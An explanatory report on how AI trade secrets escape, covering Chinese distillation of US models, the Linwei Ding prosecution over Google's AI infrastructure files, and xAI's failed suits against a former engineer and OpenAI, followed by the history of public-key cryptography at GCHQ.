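US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026. According to the Reuters investigation, the Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China threatened countermeasures if the United States constrained its models. By mid-October, Washington had not used the Entity List in response to distillation, according to the newsletter article *Washington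 Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Chinese developers have asked their own regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the company mainly protects transcripts of Claude's reasoning, which it considers the most valuable data for copying, and that it has turned away significant revenue as a result. Anthropic's filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

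These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they can include only the extraction it detects. Even a 99% cut in the exchanges alleged against Alibaba would leave 288,000, far more than the o1 experiment needed. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning tokens. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls distillation "an unavoidable problem" in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.

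The US government also tightened the supply of chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November and covers some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Zhipu had expected to release its GLM-5.5 model that month, but VOA, citing Reuters, reports that it was behind schedule. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

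### Theft, reverse engineering or a broken contract

The accusing labs and the US agencies do not object to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it legitimate, Google sells tools for it, and the agencies call it useful. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, describes a debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". That boundary depends on what the copier took and how.

The simplest case is a customer who signs up under its own name, pays for answers and trains a rival model on them. Doing this without permission breaks Anthropic's terms and usually OpenAI's, which allow exceptions. But the customer has obtained only text the lab sells to the public, and working backwards from it looks like lawful reverse engineering, so "breach of contract" describes this case better than "theft". Google calls model extraction "effectively" a form of intellectual property theft, but also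 says attackers can do it through legitimate access.

A lab has a stronger case if the copier used deception. The federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means of getting a secret, and Anthropic alleges misrepresentation when it says that the labs copying its model used fraudulent accounts. A lab must still show that the copier obtained a secret, which is difficult when any customer could have bought the same answers.

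Copying a model's hidden reasoning comes closest to theft, because the lab deliberately withholds and protects it. A copier who gets it through deception has arguably acquired a trade secret by improper means. Google's example involves hidden reasoning. VOA reported that OpenAI later claimed to have disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and to have linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Bans, filters and sanctions do not test any of these legal arguments.

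### Why a copier looks closer than it is

Benchmarks score a model's answers, which are also what a student model learns to imitate. Suppose a lab's own training methods are 18 months behind the leader's. It collects answers from the leader's newest model and four months later releases a model that scores nearly as well. Outsiders would conclude that the lab is four months behind, which is true of its model but not of its methods. They would discover the larger gap only if the lab could no longer get the leader's answers.

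Anthropic reports an episode that shows this dependence. When it released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from the old one, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A lab with equally good methods would have had less reason to switch so quickly.

Distillation should matter most in post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking it would slow Chinese labs' intermediate releases in the near term, because these depend on post-training, whereas limits on rented computing would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. A good distilled model is therefore weak evidence about the lab's post-training methods but better evidence about its pretraining, because a model with a poor base gains much less from distillation.

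People disagree about how much of the gap distillation has closed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several, including engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP's report charts the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Later, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The US agencies date the distillation campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the gap narrowed mostly before the campaigns and widened during their first year. Copying may have kept it from widening further. SCSP concludes that benchmark data cannot separate Chinese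 labs' own progress from what they gained by distillation.

The delay to GLM-5.5 came a month after Anthropic's new defences, but it isn't a clean test because the chip rule took effect at the same time. A cleaner test would be to train one base model twice, with and without a teacher's answers. DeepSeek's work on R1 and the public projects that followed it covered only training without a teacher.

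Distillation can also make a secret seem to end earlier than it did. The Shanghai team's student model reproduced some of o1's scores while the team was still wrong about o1's method. Counting that model as a reproduction would imply that the method stayed secret for ten and a half weeks after the product launch. A distilled model can therefore show when a lab stopped being the only one with an ability, but not when its method stopped being secret.

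## The prosecution of Linwei Ding over Google's AI secrets

Lawyers for Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, could challenge the evidence against him at trial, whereas the accusations about distillation rest mainly on the accusers' own figures. The court documents also give unusually exact dates. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge has since overturned the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing.

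### The copying and how Google found it

Ding, a Chinese national, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He wrote software that helped graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most labs use for training, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software.

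The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that Ding began copying material from internal Google documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop on 21 May 2022. He then converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection, and the uploads continued until 2 May 2023.

Prosecutors' count of the files rose from more than 500 in the first indictment, in March 2024, to more than 1,000 in the second, in February 2025. The final count was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The government claimed that 105 of them contained trade secrets.

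About three weeks after the first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young company in Beijing, emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month. Ding spent the following winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

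On 24 November 2023 Ding presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. Five days later he sent colleagues a document that mentioned their experience with Google's 10,000-chip platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google first noticed an upload in early December, when Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all the Google material he held. He did not mention the earlier uploads, which Google had not yet found. On three days that month a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made him appear to be working in the United States.

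Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned about the Beijing presentation, cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads. He had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

| Event | Date | Months after first upload |
|---|---|---|
| First upload | 21 May 2022 | 0 |
| Last of the main uploads | 2 May 2023 | 11 |
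| Google finds the main uploads | 29 December 2023 | 19 |
| First indictment | 5 March 2024 | 21 |
| Guilty verdict | 29 January 2026 | 44 |
| Judge overturns the espionage convictions | 20 August 2026 | 51 |
| Sentence | 1 September 2026 | 51 |

Google's logs had recorded the uploads all along, and investigators apparently found them the same day they had a reason to look. The uploads therefore went unnoticed for most of the 19 months because nobody had a reason to check. Google also had an automatic alert for employees whose badge and network login appeared in different places, but the indictment does not mention an alert in Ding's case.

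### What the files described

A large training run splits its calculations among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow or the software distributes work poorly, expensive chips sit idle. The trade secrets in the case concern this problem, and prosecutors sorted them into seven categories.

Two categories cover the hardware of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), including the chips' instruction sets and the designs of the machines and systems that hold them. A third covers the software that runs TPUs and connects them. Two more cover the machines that Google builds around GPUs bought from another company, and the software for those machines. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for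 Theft* describes the cluster management system, another layer of Google's platform, as the platform's "brain" because it assigns tasks to chips. Zhisuan proposed to develop a system of that kind.

None of the seven categories covers the choice of training text, model architecture or the rewards in reinforcement learning. Someone who read all 105 documents could learn a great deal about the computers Google uses to train its Gemini models, but would still need a method for training one.

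This kind of know-how still raises effective compute. If better networking and scheduling raise the share of time that a company's 10,000 GPUs do useful calculation from 40% to 60%, the company gets 1.5 times as much work from the same chips on every model it trains. A small team with a few rented chips would gain almost nothing from this, though it could gain a lot from a new post-training method. The TPU designs would help only someone able to develop a chip and have it manufactured. The GPU and network designs were probably easier to use, since a company can buy GPUs, although it would have to adapt Google's designs to its own machines.

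RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight excludes chips, so the TPU blueprints are at best a borderline case. The cluster software fits the definition better, because it makes AI systems cheaper to train and run regardless of which chips they use.

### The two offences

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. To prove theft of trade secrets under section 1832 of Title 18, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received a trade secret without permission. The defendant must also have intended someone other than the owner to profit from it, and known or intended that this would injure the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Each count carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

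Economic espionage, under section 1831, covers the same acts but requires instead that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. Ding argued before the trial that the charge could not apply because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument because the statute contains no such requirement.

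Neither offence requires proof that anybody used the secret. Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft, then replaced these with seven counts of each offence, one for each category.

### The defence and the verdict

Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not trade secrets, rather than building their case on denying that he had copied them. The law defines trade secrets partly by the owner's efforts to protect them and partly by the value of keeping them secret. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), defence lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors in her opening statement that they were not there to decide whether Ding was a bad employee. She said Google had published much of the technology in patents and had marked even a cartoon "Confidential". She also compared each document to a single puzzle piece, worth little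 without the billions of dollars that Google had invested in the rest.

Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors had alleged in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose work required them. They told the jury that the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

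After three hours of deliberation, the jurors found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Juries do not give reasons, but to convict on every theft count, these jurors must have accepted that each category contained trade secrets. The verdict settles the legal question for now, but it is little evidence of how well the information was protected in practice. If the defence's figure is right, Google was relying on a very large number of people to keep the information secret.

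Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria denied both requests on the theft counts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

The espionage counts had a timing problem because most of the evidence of links to the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023, after Ding had finished the uploads for which he was charged. That evidence included an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, a presentation that cited national AI policy, and a memo about selling Zhisuan's services to government agencies and universities. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that prosecutors said a jury could find he had planned to work with the state from May 2022. They also treated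 his December 2023 download of the files to his own laptop as part of the crime. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the files by December, and that the government had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after the verdict, the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The FBI had called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

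On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, and the judge went above it because he thought it did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution to Google. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Federal sentencing ranges for theft rise with the financial loss, so the low range suggests the court did not attribute a large measurable loss to Ding.

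### Whether anyone used the files

There is no public evidence that anyone else used the files. The indictment describes Ding copying them to his own accounts, but not giving any to Rongshu, Zhisuan or a Chinese official. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

The evidence of what he planned is much stronger. He repeatedly told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. After signing the statement that he no longer had any of the files, he downloaded them to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

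The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says the material is "still gone". That may be too strong, because the FBI seized Ding's devices and searched his accounts, and nobody has publicly identified another copy. But he spent five months in China while the files were in an account he controlled, and he could have discussed them with a business partner without leaving a log. He had worked on Google's platform for more than four years, so he could also have described parts of it from memory.

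In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so they are weak evidence that the entities ever had the files.

The case doesn't show how long the secrets lasted, because it dates the theft to 2022 but gives no date for a rival's first use. No one has shown that Google lost its advantage as a result of the theft.

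### What prosecutions leave out

A theft appears in court records only if the owner notices it, investigators trace it to someone they can reach, and prosecutors decide to charge that person. As a made-up example, if companies noticed a quarter of thefts, investigators traced half of those to someone they could reach, and prosecutors charged half of those suspects, one theft in sixteen would appear in court records.

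Ding was unusually easy to notice. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology he was accused of stealing. Google discovered that he had presented at a conference, which someone who quietly joined an established company would not have done. US authorities could also still reach him, though they might not have been able to if Google had learned of the presentation ten days later.

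Foreign companies can be harder to bring to court than individuals. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Pangang Group companies, owned by the Chinese state, spent years disputing whether the government had properly served its summonses before the Justice Department dropped the case for good. Prosecutions also depend on the department's priorities. It ended its China Initiative in 2022, after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and The Wire China describes Ding's case as the kind it wanted to pursue instead. The number of prosecutions could therefore rise or fall because of a change in policy, even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

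The 19-month delay is probably shorter than the typical one, because any average leaves out thefts that nobody has discovered yet. A company that discovers a theft may also dismiss the employee quietly or sue, as xAI has done, instead of going to the FBI.

Theft is also easier to prosecute when the secret is too large to memorise. Ding's uploads gave prosecutors exact dates and a list of documents, but an engineer who remembered the Chinchilla rule would have left no such record.

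## xAI's lawsuits over the training methods of Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, tried to prove in court that a rival had learned its training methods in a job interview. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and in September it sued OpenAI, which had offered Li a job. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, handled both cases. She ordered Li to hand over his devices within days, but she dismissed the suit against OpenAI twice, the second time for good.

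Both suits rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 law that lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The act defines a trade secret the same way as the criminal law under which prosecutors charged Linwei Ding.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2025 | Li's alleged presentation to OpenAI |
| 25 July 2025 | Li's alleged copying of xAI's files |
| 11 August 2025 | xAI finds the copying in its logs |
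| 28 August 2025 | xAI sues Li |
| 2 September 2025 | Lin issues a restraining order against Li |
| 24 September 2025 | xAI sues OpenAI |
| 24 February 2026 | Lin dismisses the OpenAI suit but lets xAI try again |
| 15 June 2026 | Lin dismisses it for good |
| 30 September 2026 | The court refuses OpenAI's request for legal fees |

### The case against Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped develop and train Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he worked on components across the company's entire technology. That is normal in a team of 20, but it conflicts with the RAND team's recommendation to compartmentalize.

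In July 2025 Li received about $7 million from company-arranged sales of his xAI shares. xAI alleges that on 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files first, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. On his last day he signed a statement that he had returned all of xAI's material, much as Ding had done at Google.

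xAI found the copying after 17 days, in a routine review of logs from software that detects such transfers, whereas Google took 19 months to find Ding's main uploads. It wrote to Li the same day, and says he then changed the password of the account that held the files. At two meetings that week, with his criminal lawyer present, Li allegedly admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, and put the admission in writing by hand. He also agreed to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. But he did not supply the new password, and his lawyer said he could not remember it, a week after he had set it.

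This is xAI's account, and Li has said little in reply. Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that he had not responded to the allegations when xAI sued OpenAI. At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer conceded that Lin would issue a restraining order but objected that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li also faced a criminal investigation, which gave him good reason to stay silent whether or not the accusations are true.

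Lin issued the order that day. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from any work on generative AI at a competitor, and from discussing the subject with anyone at OpenAI, until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information was gone. He could still refuse some of the demands on Fifth Amendment grounds, pending further argument.

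Such an order limits possible harm while a case continues. Lin found enough evidence to justify it, but she did not decide what Li had taken or whether it was a trade secret, and no court seems to have decided either question since.

xAI claimed that the files could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". That is the plaintiff's own estimate, and probably a generous one. xAI had entered the market less than two years earlier, OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for ten months, and DeepSeek had published a working recipe for training them.

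### The case against OpenAI

xAI's second suit accused OpenAI of hiring at least eight of its employees to get at its secrets. Besides Li, it focused on Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who allegedly copied source code to his own device, and on an unnamed finance executive who knew about xAI's data centres. xAI claimed that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal, partly through generous pay.

OpenAI answered in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that Li had never worked there. xAI had emphasized a link to a "cloud storage location" that an OpenAI recruiter sent Li the day before he allegedly uploaded the code. OpenAI replied that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and that by xAI's own account Li had uploaded the code to a personal account. xAI also believed that Fraiture had deleted his copy before he started at OpenAI, which would make it hard for him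 to have used the files there. OpenAI maintained in its *Answer and Affirmative Defenses* that people had left xAI for reasons such as Musk's management style and an "unmanageable" work schedule.

The court papers don't make clear whether Li allegedly took xAI's secrets before or after OpenAI offered him a job. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), xAI alleged that he took them after accepting the job. OpenAI's lawyers summarised xAI's allegations the same way in one passage, but in another they said xAI claimed that OpenAI made the offer only after the theft. If the offer came after the copying, it would look more like a reward for it.

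xAI later amended its complaint to claim that OpenAI had built xAI's methods into its own training systems and gained efficiency from them, according to Mondaq's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. Lin was not persuaded. On 24 February 2026 she dismissed the case, with permission to amend it again. MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI induced the thefts or that former employees used stolen secrets once they worked there. She added that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but OpenAI was the only defendant.

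xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. Lin refused, on the ground that a company should investigate before it sues. xAI had to return with roughly the facts it already had, and its case narrowed to one event.

### The alleged presentation

xAI's final theory was that Li had disclosed Grok 4's reinforcement learning and post-training techniques in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that OpenAI wanted them because it was "lagging" in these areas and knew that its next update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning, as ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. xAI had earlier dated the presentation to 13 July 2025, the month it released Grok 4. OpenAI had told the court in October 2025 that the presentation "did not happen".

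The motive is plausible, since many labs were trying to scale up reinforcement learning that summer and had published little about how to do it at the largest scale. But if the coming update was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, its engineers had only a few weeks to apply anything they heard. The techniques could more easily have helped a later model. The theory also fits poorly with xAI's original account, which alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with the presentation and kept Li waiting until he took the source code.

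A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they support a plausible claim. Lin therefore had to decide whether OpenAI would be liable if Li had given the presentation, and on 15 June 2026 she ruled that it would not. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, sets out her two grounds.

The first concerns what OpenAI knew. When a company gets a secret from someone other than its owner, the owner must show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that it was receiving a trade secret and that the person had no right to disclose it. xAI tried to establish this through three inferences:

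1. Li showed or read aloud a slide marked "confidential".
2. The OpenAI engineers took the word to mean confidential to xAI, rather than a reference to Li's own promise to keep the recruitment process private.
3. They understood that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive.

Lin found an innocent explanation for each step. An earlier appeals court ruling therefore required xAI to allege facts that tend to exclude those explanations, and the company alleged none. Employers also routinely ask candidates about their past work, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month* quotes Lin's concern that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable whenever they did so.

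The second ground applies even if Li did disclose secrets. The Act recognises three kinds of misappropriation: acquiring, disclosing and using a secret. xAI alleged only that OpenAI received what Li presented, which is at most acquisition. Lin held that acquisition requires active conduct. Her reasoning followed a 2010 California decision, *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel*, in which the court reasoned that nobody "acquires" a thing inadvertently. If hearing a secret were enough, a company could be liable for merely possessing information that a stranger had volunteered.

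The statute's definition of acquisition does not include the word "active". It covers anyone who acquires a secret and knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. An interviewer who asks leading questions and listens carefully is also arguably not passive. But California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so engineers change labs freely and interviewers regularly meet people who know a rival's methods. Under a broader rule, one indiscreet candidate could expose the interviewer's company to a lawsuit. Lin's rule protects ordinary hiring but leaves the original lab with little recourse against a rival that only listens.

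The rule does not protect a rival that later uses the method knowingly, so xAI's remaining option would have been to show that OpenAI had used it.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, appears to avoid both of these weaknesses. It alleges active taking, and it concerns hardware files and parts, not training methods. Apple claims that one of its former engineers downloaded dozens of files through a flaw in its network while working for OpenAI, and that another former employee asked job candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. These are also only allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", according to a separate Mondaq article.

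### The fee ruling

Lin dismissed xAI's case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claim again. On 13 July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of OpenAI's legal costs. A defendant can recover fees if the plaintiff brought a trade secret claim in bad faith, meaning that the claim had no real support and the plaintiff had an improper motive. OpenAI said it had written to xAI before the suit to say there was no evidence and to ask for any facts to the contrary. It also pointed out that Musk had posted about the lawsuit before OpenAI's lawyers had a copy.

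xAI replied on 10 August that it had relied on evidence that former employees took confidential information, according to Clough (2026), in *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*. On 30 September the court refused the fees. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reports the judge's conclusion that the allegations had fallen short but "weren't objectively specious". (SpaceXAI is a newer name for xAI.) xAI thus had enough reason to suspect OpenAI to escape a penalty, but not enough facts to continue the case.

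### How a plaintiff could show use

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that its techniques influenced OpenAI's models. In many trade secret cases, outsiders can see signs of use. For example, if a salesman leaves with a customer list and his new employer starts calling those customers, it is easy to infer that the employer is using the list. A second article on Mondaq lists the signs that courts have accepted in harder cases, and three of them might seem to apply to AI.

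Copied mistakes are probably the strongest evidence of the three. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk alleged that a competitor's design software shared oddities and bugs with its own that could only have come from copied code. Two labs' training programs could share a bug in the same way, but labs sell access to the finished model, not the program that trained it. Publishing the weights wouldn't help much, because they are the result of training and don't show the steps. Similar quirks in two models' answers would be weak evidence, because both models may have learned them from the same web text, or one may have trained on the other's answers.

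Courts have also drawn inferences from a product's sudden appearance. In *Yeiser Research & Development v. Teknor Apex* (2017), a company with no previous ability to build a compact hose released one after it received another firm's confidential designs. OpenAI, by contrast, had released the first well-known reasoning model ten months before Li's alleged presentation, and people expected its next models to be better. An improvement at a frontier lab can come from more chips, better data or hundreds of small changes, so it does not indicate that the lab used any particular method.

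The third sign is implausible speed. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of starting a competitor with stolen code. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another former employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, an uncommon position that WeRide also used. The court found this sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

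Speed is much weaker evidence of theft when the secret is an AI training method. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and the method it later published required no information from inside OpenAI. Shared design choices can mislead too. Mixtral sends each token to two experts, as GPT-4 reportedly does, but Google had already published systems that did so. A shared setting would suggest theft only if it were both unusual and unpublished, and outsiders rarely learn a closed model's settings.

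All three courts ruled at an early stage. They accepted the signs as enough for a case to continue or for a temporary restriction, which requires less than proof at trial. Lin had also allowed a similar claim in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI* (2025), where the plaintiff alleged that a former employee had kept its files and that his new company quickly launched a product with similar functions. xAI could not point to a comparable product.

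Researchers often cannot explain how a finished model reaches an answer, but they know which algorithm, rewards and settings they used to train it, because they wrote the code and usually keep records of the runs. The Mondaq article seems to confuse these two kinds of knowledge when it argues that AI makes the problem worse because even the developers do not understand their models, a claim it supports with quotes from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Not understanding a model makes it harder to measure how much a stolen method improved it, which matters for damages, but someone with access to the records could still find out whether the lab used the method.

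Dated internal records would be good evidence of whether a lab used a competitor's training method. If a lab first tested an unusual way of setting rewards in the week after an interview, and one of the interviewers had suggested it in a message, a jury could infer that the idea came from the interview. If the lab's logs showed the same experiment a month before the interview, that would support independent invention. A plaintiff normally gets such records through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other. A company that cannot show any sign of use without those records may lose before it reaches that stage, as xAI did.

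Even complete records might miss a secret that passed in conversation. Suppose a candidate mentions that his old team got better results by giving partial credit for some unfinished answers. A month later, an interviewer remembers this, proposes the experiment without saying where the idea came from, and sees it work. The experiment would look ordinary in the logs, and the interviewer may sincerely believe the idea was his own. Knowledge of failures is even harder to trace. If the candidate says that his old lab spent three months on a method that never worked, the rival can save those months by not trying it, and no experiment will appear in the logs.

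xAI's two cases show the same difference between files and talk. Its software detected the alleged copying within 17 days, and Lin could order Li to surrender the devices that might hold the files. For the alleged presentation there is a date, but no court has found that it took place. Lin assumed that it had in order to rule on the motion, and OpenAI maintains that it had not. Grok 4's training methods may have reached a rival within weeks of the model's release, or Li may have disclosed nothing, and the public record is consistent with both.

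## Secrets outside AI whose full history is known

Outsiders know only about the AI secrets that got out, so the known cases may make AI secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Other fields have better records. In cryptography, the holders of several old secrets have since published when they found them. Economists have asked firms how soon rivals learn of their plans, and security researchers have counted how often two people find the same flaw in a program.

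### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces spent heavily on delivering keys safely. In 1969 the British military asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, to look into the problem, according to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999). As Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, it seemed obvious to everyone that secure communication needed some shared secret. He changed his mind after finding a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the two speakers shared no key.

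Ellis then proved that written messages could be protected in a similar way. Suppose everyone, including the eavesdropper, has three enormous tables. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x together with the message in the second table and sends back the coded text. The recipient looks up the coded text together with k in the third table, which gives the message. If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from x to k. The tables would be too large to make in practice, so his report of January 1970 showed only that a solution could exist.

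GCHQ's mathematicians spent more than three years looking for a practical version of Ellis's idea without success. In September 1973 Clifford Cocks, a recent Cambridge graduate in number theory, joined the agency. About six weeks later his mentor mentioned the idea as a curiosity, and Cocks solved the problem in about half an hour.

In his scheme the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. With P = 3 and Q = 5, N is 15, and the message 7 becomes 13. The recipient, who knows the two primes, can compute from 13 that the message leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5, and the only such number below 15 is 7. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but splitting a product of very large primes is extremely hard.

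Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson tried to prove him wrong and found other solutions instead. In the simplest, two people agree publicly on a base and a modulus (the number they divide by), say 2 and 11. Each picks a secret number, say 3 and 4, raises 2 to that power, and sends the other the remainder after dividing by 11, in this case 8 and 5. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and again takes the remainder after dividing by 11. Both get 4, which they can use as a key.

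The academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976 and the key exchange that November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the prime-number method, now called RSA after their initials. Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

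GCHQ kept its work secret even then. Williamson wanted to go public in 1976 to block Diffie and Hellman's patent application, but his managers overruled him. Singh reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of the work by the early 1980s, and that a rumour reached Diffie, probably from the NSA. In 1982 Diffie travelled to Cheltenham to ask Ellis about it, and Ellis would say only that "you people did much more with it than we did". GCHQ considered publishing in 1984 but dropped the plan when a retired intelligence officer's memoir embarrassed the government. It released Ellis's account in December 1997, shortly after his death.

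The early dates come from GCHQ's own documents, and the security researcher Ross Anderson questioned them after the release. Diffie accepts the claim of parallel invention, though he had more reason than most to object, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

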